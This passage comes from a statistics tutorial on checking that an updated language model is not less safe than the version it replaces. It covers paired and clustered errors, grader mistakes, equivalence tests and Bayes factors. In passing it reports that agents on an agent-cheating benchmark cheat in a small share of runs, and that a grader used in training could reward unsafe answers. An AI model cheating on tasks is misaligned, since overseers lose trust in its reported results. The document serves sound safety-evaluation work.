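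### Asking the same question several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Some of the 48 discordant prompts may therefore reflect chance. Zhang and colleagues note that two runs of an identical model can give different scores. Running the incumbent twice on the same prompts shows how much disagreement chance alone produces. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for detecting behaviour changes between model versions, includes this comparison as a check.

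Miller divides the variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to random answers. Asking each question K times reduces only the second part:

standard error = √((prompt variance + answer variance / K) / n)

Suppose the prompts account for 0.006 of the example's variance of 0.024, and randomness in the answers accounts for the other 0.018. With ten answers per prompt from each version, the standard error falls from 0.35 to 0.20 points. Collecting more answers per prompt can't bring it below 0.17. An analyst who counted the 20,000 pairs of answers as independent observations would get 0.11, which is far too small.

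Asking each question several times is still often worthwhile. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points with an unpaired comparison and 8 with a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

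Some evaluators rerun a whole benchmark several times and use the spread of the total scores as their margin of error. Wang objects that the spread measures only the randomness in the answers. A model that always gave the same answers would have no spread, yet a fresh set of requests would still produce a different score. The method is valid only for a developer who cares only about the requests in the benchmark.

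The developer also should not remove the randomness by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Miller warns that this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. It could also hide failures that users would still see at the normal setting. A request that draws an unsafe answer one time in five at that setting might never draw one at the lowest temperature.

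### Families of prompts and repeated scenarios

Benchmark builders often stretch a small set of requests by rewording them, translating them or adding standard tricks for getting past a model's refusals. If an update weakens the model's refusal of one request, it will probably weaken its refusal of the reworded versions too. The developer should then calculate a *clustered* standard error, which treats each family of related prompts as the unit:

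standard error = √(sum over families of (sum of deviations in the family)²) / n

A deviation is a prompt's score of +1, 0 or −1 minus the average score. The standard error calculation sums the deviations within each family before squaring the total, so the standard error grows when those deviations share a sign.

The correction can be large. On real data from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

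Suppose the 2,000 prompts are 200 requests in ten wordings each, and the scores of two wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be if the prompts were independent, so the benchmark gives about as much information as 540 independent prompts. The standard error rises from 0.35 to 0.67 points, and the upper limit for the candidate's regression rises from 1.08 to 1.7 points. The calculations are routine, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes both paired and clustered versions.

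The same problem is worse in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, because scenarios take a lot of work to build. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

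OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Astra could have cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The standard error across scenarios would then be 0.8 points, as large as the average itself. More runs would measure Astra's behaviour on that one scenario more precisely, but they would reveal little about how many other tasks it would cheat on. The 0.3-point gap between the two models could also come from a single scenario. Results from scenarios that share an environment may also be correlated, which would further reduce the independent evidence.

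Suppose that in a release test, the change in an agent's cheating rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 scenarios, the standard error is 10 / √25 = 2 points, even if the developer runs each scenario a million times. Supporting a 1-point margin with 80% power would take about 620 scenarios.

A score can therefore be stable over repeated runs and still not generalise to other requests. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight Norwegian scenarios, ten times each. For the safety-trained models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. Part of this convergence is automatic, because the nine runs came from the same ten. The convergence also shows only that the score is repeatable on those eight scenarios, so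 the paper limits its claims to a fixed set of scenarios. A developer who wants to generalise to other requests needs more scenarios.

### When the grader makes mistakes

People can't read every answer in a large test, so developers often have another language model mark each answer safe or unsafe. Suppose this *grader* catches a share s of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. Then:

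measured unsafe rate = f + (s − f) × true unsafe rate

If the grader catches the same share s of unsafe answers and wrongly flags the same share f of safe ones for both versions, a true difference of δ is measured as (s − f) × δ. A grader that catches 80% of unsafe answers and flags 1% of safe ones makes a true regression of 1 point look like 0.79 points. These errors pull the measured difference towards zero, which helps a worse candidate pass. The developer can compensate by testing against a margin of 0.79 points instead of 1.

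Grading errors also add noise. If the grader errs independently on the two answers to a prompt, the share of discordant prompts rises from 2.4% to about 4.1%, mostly because of false alarms. Together with the smaller margin, this raises the number of prompts needed from about 1,500 to 4,100.

Grading errors are worse when their rates differ between the two models. Suppose the grader still catches 80% of the incumbent's unsafe answers but only 60% of the candidate's. The measured rates become 2.58% and 2.42%, so a true regression of 0.4 points looks like an improvement of 0.16. A larger benchmark would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Differences in false alarms matter even more, because nearly all the answers are safe. If the grader flags 1% of the incumbent's safe answers and none of the candidate's, the measured difference shifts by almost one percentage point in the candidate's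 favour.

An update can cause such a shift by changing the model's style. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that language models used as graders tend to prefer longer answers, more confident answers and answers like their own. The danger is greatest if the developer used the same grader to train the candidate, since training would then have rewarded unsafe answers that the grader mistakes for safe ones.

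At a minimum, the same grader should mark both versions, using the same instructions. If the grader has changed since the incumbent's stored answers were marked, the developer should regrade them. The system instructions, temperature, tools and length limits should also be the same for both versions. Gautam and colleagues found that the choice of grader substantially affected safety scores. Their smallest grader gave a mild or passing mark to 44% of the answers that their strongest grader, a GPT-5 model, rated as severe failures. For two larger graders, the figure was about 10%. Much of the disagreement came from some graders scoring higher overall than others, a difference that cancels when one grader marks both versions. Disagreement caused by the *auditor*, the model that plays the user and probes for weaknesses, did not cancel in the same way, so a test built on conversations also needs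 a fixed auditor.

A different grader might reach a different verdict on the same two versions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how results vary with the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. In applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small. More data made the problem worse, because the interval narrowed while the error from the grader did not shrink. Some of this error should cancel in a paired comparison, but repeating the comparison with a second grader is an easy way to check.

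#### Checking for a grader that favours one version

When failures are rare, a grader's agreement with people is weak evidence that it works, though developers often cite it. A grader that marked every answer safe would agree with perfect human labels on 98% of the incumbent's answers and 97.6% of the candidate's, and would miss every failure. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point quality scales, the risk of a false finding was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". For yes/no marks, better agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

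A better check is to pick prompts at random and have people label both versions' answers without knowing which version wrote them. The developer can then compare the grader's misses and false alarms on each version. The same labels can correct the result through *prediction-powered inference*, the method Arawjo recommends:

corrected difference = grader's difference on all prompts + average of (human difference − grader's difference) on the labelled prompts

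The correction has its own standard error. With the 80% and 1% rates above, labelling 400 random prompts would add an error of about 0.8 points, which is too much for a 1-point margin. People could instead check all of the roughly 100 prompts on which the grader flagged at least one answer, plus 300 random prompts from the rest. With suitable weights, this reduces the added error to about 0.4 points. Checking only the flagged answers would never uncover the unsafe answers that the grader missed.

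*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a different method, which certifies that a single model's failure rate is below a limit. The method estimates the grader's s and f from a small labelled set, then adjusts the passing threshold to allow for the grader's errors and the uncertainty about their size. A developer using it to compare two versions would have to estimate s and f separately for each.

### Small samples and rare failures

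Most of the intervals so far rely on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise its use on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained a single model's true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty. They accept that the theorem works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

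Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small paired comparisons, but Arawjo later compared many methods on samples of fewer than 100 and found that a simple formula by Bonett and Price was much faster than the Bayesian method and more reliable in the worst cases. Arawjo also advises against using *bootstrap* intervals for samples this small. These intervals are computed by repeatedly resampling the data. On paired yes/no results, none of the bootstrap methods produced intervals that contained the true difference as often as their stated confidence level, even with 100 items.

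A safety benchmark can have thousands of prompts and still be a small sample in the sense that matters, because the evidence about a difference comes from the discordant prompts. The Bonett–Price method adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of prompts, then applies the usual formula. For 2,000 prompts, the 95% intervals for δ in points are:

| Unsafe from incumbent only | Unsafe from candidate only | Usual interval | Bonett–Price interval |
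|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | −0.28 to +1.08 | −0.29 to +1.09 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.02 to +0.32 | −0.07 to +0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −0.14 to +0.14 |

With 48 discordant prompts the choice hardly matters. With none, the usual interval wrongly implies that the developer has proved the two versions identical.

The Bonett–Price interval is still an approximation. To guarantee a false-clearance rate below 5% at any sample size, the developer needs an exact test or a bound that holds for every distribution of scores. Zhang and colleagues use one such bound, *Hoeffding's inequality*, which requires only the range of the scores. On 2,000 prompts it adds 5.5 points to the observed difference, compared with 0.57 under the normal approximation, and reducing that margin to 1 point takes about 60,000 prompts. An exact test designed for yes/no results is much less conservative, so it is the better choice when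 there are few discordant prompts.

Neither remedy works for a benchmark made of a few large families, because both assume independent prompts. The clustered standard error isn't reliable there either, since it needs many families. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a *hierarchical* Bayesian model had the right coverage for clustered questions at every sample size they tried. Such a model gives each family its own failure rate and estimates how much the rates vary between families. It had some advantage in their simulations, because they used the same model to generate the data. For a comparison of two versions, the model should also let the difference between them vary by family. With only 25 scenarios, the interval will often be wide, because 25 are too few to estimate precisely how much scenarios differ.

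## Running the two one-sided tests and the non-inferiority test

With a margin m, an observed difference and its standard error (SE), the developer can run the two one-sided tests (TOST) in two lines of arithmetic. They measure how far the observed difference lies from each end of the null region, in standard errors:

z_lower = (observed difference + m) / SE

z_upper = (m − observed difference) / SE

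A large z_lower is evidence against a δ of −m or less, and a large z_upper is evidence against a δ of +m or more. At the 5% level, each must exceed 1.645, and the developer declares equivalence only if both do. For the 2,000 prompts and a margin of 1 point:

z_lower = (0.4 + 1) / 0.346 ≈ 4.04, p ≈ 0.00003

z_upper = (1 − 0.4) / 0.346 ≈ 1.73, p ≈ 0.042

Both tests pass, so the two versions are equivalent at the 5% level. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values, 0.042.

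Running both tests at 5% keeps the false-clearance rate at or below 5%, rather than raising it to 10%, because the candidate must pass both. If the true regression is 1 point or more, the upper test wrongly rules it out at most 5% of the time, and requiring a pass on the lower test as well can only reduce this rate.

The same procedure can be run by looking at a confidence interval. The condition z_upper > 1.645 is the same as

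observed difference + 1.645 × SE < m

and the left-hand side is the upper end of the 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. The lower test works the same way. TOST at the 5% level therefore declares equivalence exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between −m and +m. Here it runs from −0.17 to +0.97 points.

The non-inferiority test uses only z_upper. Its p-value here is also 0.042, so the candidate is non-inferior at the 5% level. Equivalence needs more prompts because the tests must rule out differences beyond both margins. If the versions are equally safe and 2.4% of prompts are discordant, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,500 prompts for non-inferiority and about 2,060 for equivalence.

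Some software asks for the margin in standard deviations instead of percentage points. Campbell and Gustafson warn that the test is invalid if the analyst uses the observed standard deviation, because the hypothesis would change with the results.

### The origin in generic drugs

Schuirmann (1987), then at the FDA, made the case for TOST in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The problem was how to decide whether two formulations of a drug, such as a brand-name medicine and a generic copy, deliver the same amount of it into the blood. The statistician W. J. Westlake had already proposed the interval version of the test, and Schuirmann showed that the two versions always agree.

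Drug companies commonly used what Schuirmann calls the power approach, which began with a test for any difference. If the result was non-significant, and they estimated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin, they declared the drugs equivalent. This is more careful than relying on non-significance alone, but it can fail a study for being more precise. In Schuirmann's example, with a margin of 20 units, an observed difference of 10 passes if the standard error is 6 and fails if it is 2.

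With 2,000 prompts, the candidate would pass under the power approach, with an estimated power of 82%. With 20,000 prompts and the same rates, it would fail because the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.0003. It would fail even though the larger sample rules out a 1-point regression far more firmly, with a 90% interval from +0.22 to +0.58 points. The power approach also doesn't keep the rate of false clearances to 5%. Schuirmann calculated that this rate could reach 9.6% in a moderately large study and would approach 20% as studies grew.

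Regulators now apply TOST to generic drugs through the 80–125% rule. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (Möllenhoff, Loingeville and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FDA and the European Medicines Agency compare total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration in the blood. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Because 1.25 is 1 / 0.80, these limits are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale that analysts use, with a margin of ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223.

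The whole confidence interval has to fit within the limits, not just the estimate, so a generic that measures 20% weaker than the original would fail, although people sometimes think the rule allows it. If the standard error is 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, the observed ratio must be between about 0.91 and 1.10.

### Choosing between 5% and 2.5%

Bioequivalence trials run each one-sided test at 5%, while non-inferiority trials usually use 2.5%. At 2.5%, z_upper must exceed 1.96, and the matching interval is the 95% one. For the candidate, this choice decides the result, and so do several others:

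| Analysis of the 2,000 prompts | Upper end of the interval, in points | Result with a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5% level | 0.97 | Pass |
| Paired, 2.5% level | 1.08 | Fail |
| Unpaired, 5% level | 1.16 | Fail |
| Paired, 5% level, one more unsafe answer from the candidate only | 1.03 | Fail |
| Paired, 5% level, 200 requests in ten related wordings each | 1.50 | Fail |

The unpaired analysis and the one with related wordings use the larger standard errors calculated earlier, 0.46 and 0.67 points.

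The developer has to fix the significance level in advance, like the margin, because picking it after seeing the data could produce either verdict. For a safety release, 2.5% is the better default. It follows medical practice for the claim the developer wants to make, and at the 5% level a single additional unsafe answer would have reversed the verdict. The stricter level needs only about a quarter more prompts.

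Failing the test does not show that the candidate is unacceptably worse. In *Confirming the Null*, Dale (2023) counts a hypothesis as confirmed if the confidence interval lies wholly inside the hypothesised range and rejected if it lies wholly outside. If the interval lies partly inside, the result is inconclusive. At the 2.5% level the candidate's result is inconclusive, because the interval from −0.28 to +1.08 contains both tolerable and intolerable regressions. Only an interval wholly above +1 would show that the regression is too large. *REACT to NHST* (2023) criticises the standard TOST for reporting just two outcomes, which gives a clearly worse candidate the same result as one tested on too small a benchmark. Publishing the interval with the verdict lets readers tell these cases apart.

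### What the 5% limit promises

The limit on false clearances applies to repeated use of the test. Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues explain in *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests* that, in the long run, anyone who follows the rule will wrongly declare equivalence no more than 5% of the time.

The share of passing candidates that are bad can differ from the test's 5% error rate, because it also depends on how many of the candidates tested are bad. Suppose a developer runs the non-inferiority test at the 5% level on 100 candidates, with 2,000 prompts each. An equally safe candidate has about an 89% chance of passing, and a bad one, with a 1-point regression, has a 5% chance. If 10 of the 100 are bad and the rest are equally safe, about 80 good candidates and 0.5 bad ones pass, so fewer than 1% of those that pass are bad. If 90 are bad, about 9 good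 candidates and 4.5 bad ones pass, so about a third of those that pass are bad.

A pass therefore does not mean that this candidate has a 95% probability of being acceptable, because calculating that probability requires a prior, which TOST does not use.

The limit also depends on a correct standard error and an interval that leaves no more than 5% on either side. *REACT to NHST* cites the statisticians Berger and Hsu, who found that several TOST procedures did not keep to their stated error rates.

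### When the benchmark is too small to pass

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction. If that distance is larger than the margin, the interval cannot fit inside the null region, and TOST cannot establish equivalence whatever the observed difference. On the 500-prompt benchmark with 12 discordant prompts, even a 6 to 6 split would give an interval of ±1.14 points, which is too wide for a 1-point margin. At the same 2.4% rate of discordant prompts, TOST would need at least about 650 prompts to establish equivalence.

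TOST is also needlessly strict just above that size, because its actual false-clearance rate is below 5%. Statisticians have known of a more powerful test for some time. It ignores the sign of the observed difference and asks whether its size is surprisingly small for a true difference of m. If δ is exactly m, the size of the observed difference follows a *folded normal* distribution, a bell curve centred on m with the part below zero flipped over to the positive side. The analyst finds the threshold u that the size falls below only 5% of the time:

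0.05 = Φ((u − m) / SE) − Φ((−u − m) / SE)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. We declare equivalence if the absolute observed difference is smaller than u. Romano (2005), in *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses*, proved that a most powerful test exists when the estimate is normally distributed with a known variance. For a single difference, this is the folded-normal test. In large samples, TOST is just as powerful.

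For a 1-point margin, with 2.4% of prompts discordant, the chance that an equally safe candidate passes at the 5% level is:

| Prompts | Standard error in points | TOST | Folded-normal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.69 | 0% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 31% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 79% | 79% |

Möllenhoff and colleagues compared TOST with the folded-normal test on simulated drug trials with 40 patients. When each patient received only one formulation and patients varied greatly, TOST declared identical formulations equivalent on total exposure in 13.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the folded-normal test. The false-clearance rate was 2.2% for TOST and 5.4% for the folded-normal test, against an intended 5%. When each patient received both formulations, both tests passed identical formulations in nearly every trial. This crossover design, which corresponds to giving both model versions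 the same prompts, helped far more than changing the test.

The folded-normal test has a drawback that Schuirmann had found in Hauck and Anderson's test, an earlier rival to TOST. In one of Schuirmann's hypothetical examples, the two one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, so the study is far from ruling out a large difference in either direction. Hauck and Anderson's method subtracts one from the other, which gives a p-value of 0.04. Schuirmann objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have no chance of showing equivalence.

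The folded-normal test can also pass inadequate studies. On 500 prompts, it would declare equivalence after a 6 to 6 split, although the data do not rule out a 1-point regression at the 5% level. Its threshold starts to rise again once the standard error exceeds the margin. With a standard error of 20 points, an observed regression of 1.2 points would count as evidence that the true regression is below 1 point. The test still meets the 5% limit, but so would releasing a random 5% of candidates without testing them.

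Another remedy, the α-TOST, keeps the two one-sided tests but raises their significance level just enough to bring the actual false-clearance rate up to the intended one. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) extends the method to several outcomes, and the error rate stayed below the limit in its simulations. The α-TOST, too, can clear a candidate that would fail under an ordinary 90% interval.

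Developers who need only non-inferiority can avoid this dispute. The one-sided test already uses its full 5% error rate, and a candidate that does better than the incumbent can still pass on a small benchmark. With 500 prompts and 12 discordant pairs, the candidate would pass if it did worse on 5 of those pairs and the incumbent did worse on 7. For an equivalence claim, adding prompts is better than using a more sophisticated test.

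### Equivalence tests on four safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, which Gringras first posted in March 2026, applied TOST to safety benchmarks on a large scale. It compared the same model with and without a *scaffold*, the software that organises its work, but comparing two versions of a model poses the same statistical problem.

Gringras gave six models the same 2,617 test items in four ways. In the baseline, the model answered directly. The ReAct scaffold let it reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, which the first could then revise once. The map-reduce scaffold split each question into sub-questions, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

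Gringras chose the 2-point margin as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and calculated 90% intervals by resampling whole test items, keeping all the answers to each item together.

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Their 90% intervals, −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, lay within the margin, so both scaffolds were equivalent to direct answering. Both declines were also statistically significant. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

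The results on the separate benchmarks were very different. The table shows the change in safe answers in points, with 90% intervals. Negative numbers mean the updated model was less safe, so the sign is the reverse of δ's. An asterisk marks equivalence.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.21 (−0.72 to +0.31)* | −7.55 (−8.58 to −6.48) | −8.31 (−9.16 to −7.52) |
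| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | +0.28 (−1.13 to +1.70)* | +2.06 (+0.85 to +3.31) | +0.24 (−1.54 to +2.07) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.63 (−0.06 to +1.29)* | +4.13 (+3.20 to +5.12) | −19.35 (−20.54 to −18.14) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.24 (−6.39 to −4.13) | −0.48 (−1.24 to +0.28)* | +6.68 (+5.04 to +8.35) |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons established equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold had passed on average because gains elsewhere partly offset a loss of almost 8 points on BBQ. With a margin of 1 point, only ReAct on BBQ would have passed.

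Four of the other eight comparisons would pass a one-sided non-inferiority test with the same 2-point margin. They failed the equivalence test only because the updated model improved, or may have improved, by more than 2 points. In the remaining four, the whole interval lies beyond a 2-point loss, so these are clear regressions in the score rather than inconclusive results.

A score can change without a change in safety, however. On BBQ, some questions can be answered from the passage and others cannot, in which case the unbiased response is to say that the answer can't be determined. Under the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable questions but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the unanswerable ones. Much of the loss on this benchmark therefore came from answerable questions, not from more bias on the unanswerable ones. Under map-reduce, the sub-questions usually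 omitted the multiple-choice options. In a follow-up on BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for a fifth.

An improved score can also hide a regression. XSTest/OR-Bench counts both refusing harmless requests and answering dangerous ones as failures, and three quarters of its prompts are harmless. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's score rose because it refused 37.1% of the harmless requests instead of 57.1%, while Llama 4's refusal rate on the dangerous requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. A developer worried about dangerous answers would have to test the dangerous requests separately.

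The differences between models were larger still. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.24 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

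## Computing the Bayes factor for a negligible difference

The candidate passed TOST at the 5% level, but the result was inconclusive at 2.5%. The Bayes factor for equivalence measures how strongly the data from the 2,000 prompts support equivalence, which neither TOST result does.

The Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that δ is inside the null region with the hypothesis that δ is outside it. Each hypothesis covers many values of δ, and each value predicts different data. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) explain in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence* that such a *composite* hypothesis makes no definite prediction until the analyst gives each of its values a weight. For example, the hypothesis that the unsafe rate has risen by at least 1 point covers a rise of 1.1 points, which could occasionally produce the observed rise of 0.4 points, and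 a rise of 15 points, which practically never would. How well this hypothesis predicted the data depends on how much weight the prior gives each of these rises.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

The simplest prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. Its standard deviation, the *prior scale* τ, expresses how large a difference the developer thought plausible before testing. With τ = 1, the developer expects about two thirds of updates to change the unsafe rate by less than 1 point, and 95% to change it by less than 2.

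By Bayes' theorem, the probability that δ is inside the null region, given the data, is

P(inside | data) = P(inside) × P(data | inside) / P(data)

Here P(data | inside) is the weighted average of the probability of the data over all the values of δ in the region. The same equation holds for "outside", and dividing one by the other removes P(data). Rearranging the result gives

P(data | inside) / P(data | outside) = posterior odds of equivalence / prior odds of equivalence

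The left-hand side is the Bayes factor, so the analyst only needs to find the shares of the prior and the posterior that lie between −m and +m. In *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, Morey and Rouder (2011) developed Bayes factors for null hypotheses that cover a small range of negligible differences, and suggested them to researchers who use equivalence tests. Their tests are for a single sample, which suits a paired comparison because each prompt contributes one score of +1, 0 or −1. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues use the same ratio for trials that compare two groups of patients.

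If the observed difference varies normally around δ, the posterior is also normal, with

posterior mean = observed difference × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

posterior standard deviation = √(τ² × SE² / (τ² + SE²))

For the 2,000 prompts, the observed difference is 0.4 points and its standard error is 0.346. With τ = 1, the posterior mean is 0.357 points and the posterior standard deviation 0.327. The calculation with a 1-point margin is then:

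prior probability of equivalence = 68.3%, odds of 2.15 to 1

posterior probability of equivalence = 97.5%, odds of 39.4 to 1

Bayes factor = 39.4 / 2.15 ≈ 18

The data are about 18 times more probable if the difference is negligible than if it is not. They still suggest that the candidate is slightly worse, since the posterior probability that it is less safe than the incumbent, by any amount, is 86%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis makes it easy to calculate the probability that one model outperforms another.

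If the test used 200 requests, each in ten related wordings, the standard error would be 0.67 points and the Bayes factor would fall from 18 to about 4.

### Why a vaguer prior raises the factor

A developer who knows little about the update might choose a wider prior to avoid prejudging the result. This strongly affects the Bayes factor:

| Prior scale in points | Prior probability of equivalence | Posterior probability of equivalence | Bayes factor |
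|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 97.5% | 18 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 95.9% | 125 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 95.8% | 555 |

The data are the same in every row, and the posterior probability of equivalence falls slightly as the factor grows thirtyfold.

A wider prior hardly changes the relative weights inside the null region, because the region has fixed ends. The average probability density of the observed 0.4 points, given a δ inside the region, is 0.50 per point when τ = 1 and 0.48 when τ = 20. The range outside is unbounded, so as τ grows, more of its weight moves to differences of 10, 20 or 40 points, under which an observed difference of 0.4 is practically impossible. This lowers the average density outside from 0.027 to 0.0009. The Bayes factor rises because the hypothesis of a non-negligible difference now predicts the data less well, although the evidence about regressions of 1 or 2 points has not changed.

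Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, link this effect to Lindley's paradox, in which a very spread-out alternative increases the support for the null hypothesis. They also explain that the posterior probability hardly changes because widening a single normal prior moves most of its weight outside the null region, which lowers the prior odds of equivalence and offsets the rise in the Bayes factor. An analyst who reports only the Bayes factor leaves out this drop in the prior odds.

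A prior scale of 20 points is also unrealistic in the running example. The incumbent answers about 2% of the requests unsafely, so no update can reduce that rate by more than about 2 points. Much of the Bayes factor of 555 arises because this prior gives a 46% probability to reductions of more than 2 points, which are impossible.

#### An observed regression of 0.9 points

Suppose the 48 discordant prompts had split 33 to 15 against the candidate. The observed regression would be 0.9 points, just short of the margin, and the p-value for non-inferiority would be 0.39. The Bayesian results depend heavily on the prior:

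| Prior scale in points | Prior probability of equivalence | Posterior probability of equivalence | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 91.6% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 72.6% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 61.9% | 8.6 |
| 20 | 4.0% | 61.4% | 38 |

With a prior scale of 20, the Bayes factor is 38 in favour of equivalence, but there is still a 39% probability that the difference is too large to ignore. The factor is large only because the analyst gave equivalence a prior probability of 4%. With the same prior, an observed regression of 1.2 points, which is beyond the margin, would still produce a factor of about 9 in favour of equivalence, although the posterior probability of equivalence would be only 28%.

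The first row has the opposite problem. The data there favour a non-negligible difference by about 2 to 1, yet the posterior probability of equivalence is 92%, because the narrow prior already put almost all its probability on equivalence. A developer can therefore choose a wide prior to get an impressive Bayes factor or a narrow one to get an impressive posterior probability. Reporting the prior probability, the posterior probability and the Bayes factor together exposes either choice.

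A reader might apply the factor of 38 to even odds instead of the prior's own 4% and get a 97% probability that the difference is negligible. The arithmetic is valid, but the result still relies on the assumption that a non-negligible difference would probably be very large, with an even chance of exceeding 14 points. The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the prior odds between the two hypotheses, but it does depend on how the prior distributes probability within each one. Linde and van Ravenzwaaij's description of it as independent of a researcher's prior beliefs, unlike posterior probabilities, is therefore true only of the prior odds.

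### Verbal scales

Researchers often translate Bayes factors into words. On the scale the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery published in 1995, a factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is "positive" evidence, 20 to 150 is "strong" and anything higher is "very strong". Linde and van Ravenzwaaij also mention an older scale with thresholds at 3, 10, 30 and 100.

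On the 1995 scale, the original result of 28 against 20 is positive evidence of equivalence when τ = 1, strong when τ = 5 and very strong when τ = 20. The label changes from "positive" to "strong" when τ is about 1.1 points, so a trivial change in the prior could change the reported conclusion. Unlike the significance level of TOST, these thresholds also do not limit false clearances to a stated rate.

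The words can also encourage readers to treat the factor as the odds that a hypothesis is true. Wong et al. (2022), who surveyed 108 people, including psychology researchers, statistical methodologists and applied researchers from other fields, considered this one of the two most worrying misreadings they found. The other was forgetting that a Bayes factor measures only *relative* evidence, so the better-supported hypothesis may also have predicted the data poorly. The wording in expert papers can invite the first mistake. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues say a factor of 11 shows that the null hypothesis is over 11 times more likely than the alternative given the data, which is true only if the two were equally likely beforehand.

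### A Bayes factor for exactly zero

Many published Bayes factors "for equivalence" test whether the difference is exactly zero. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues recommend this because "no arbitrary band needs to be established". They reanalysed a trial that gave surgical patients red blood cells stored for either at most 10 days or at least 21 days. The original p-value for a difference in organ dysfunction was 0.44. The Bayes factor in favour of exactly zero difference was 11.04. When they instead defined differences of up to 0.05 standard deviations as negligible, it was 19.09.

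The gap is much wider for the 2,000 prompts:

| Prior scale in points | Factor for exactly zero | Factor for a difference within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 18 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 125 |
| 20 | 30 | 555 |

The test of zero counts a true regression of 0.3 points as evidence against the candidate, although the developer has decided to tolerate it. More data make this worse. With 20,000 prompts, the same unsafe rates and τ = 1, the data favour a non-zero difference over zero by about 79 to 1, but they also favour a difference within the margin over a larger one by more than 30 million to 1. One reason Morey and Rouder give for using an interval is that, in large samples, small and uninteresting deviations lead researchers to reject a useful hypothesis.

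A candidate can be measurably worse than its predecessor and still be acceptable. TOST allows for this because it can establish equivalence even when the confidence interval excludes zero, which van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues find counter-intuitive. Testing for a difference of exactly zero avoids choosing a margin, but the developer doesn't need to know whether the difference is exactly zero.

### Checking a credible interval against the region

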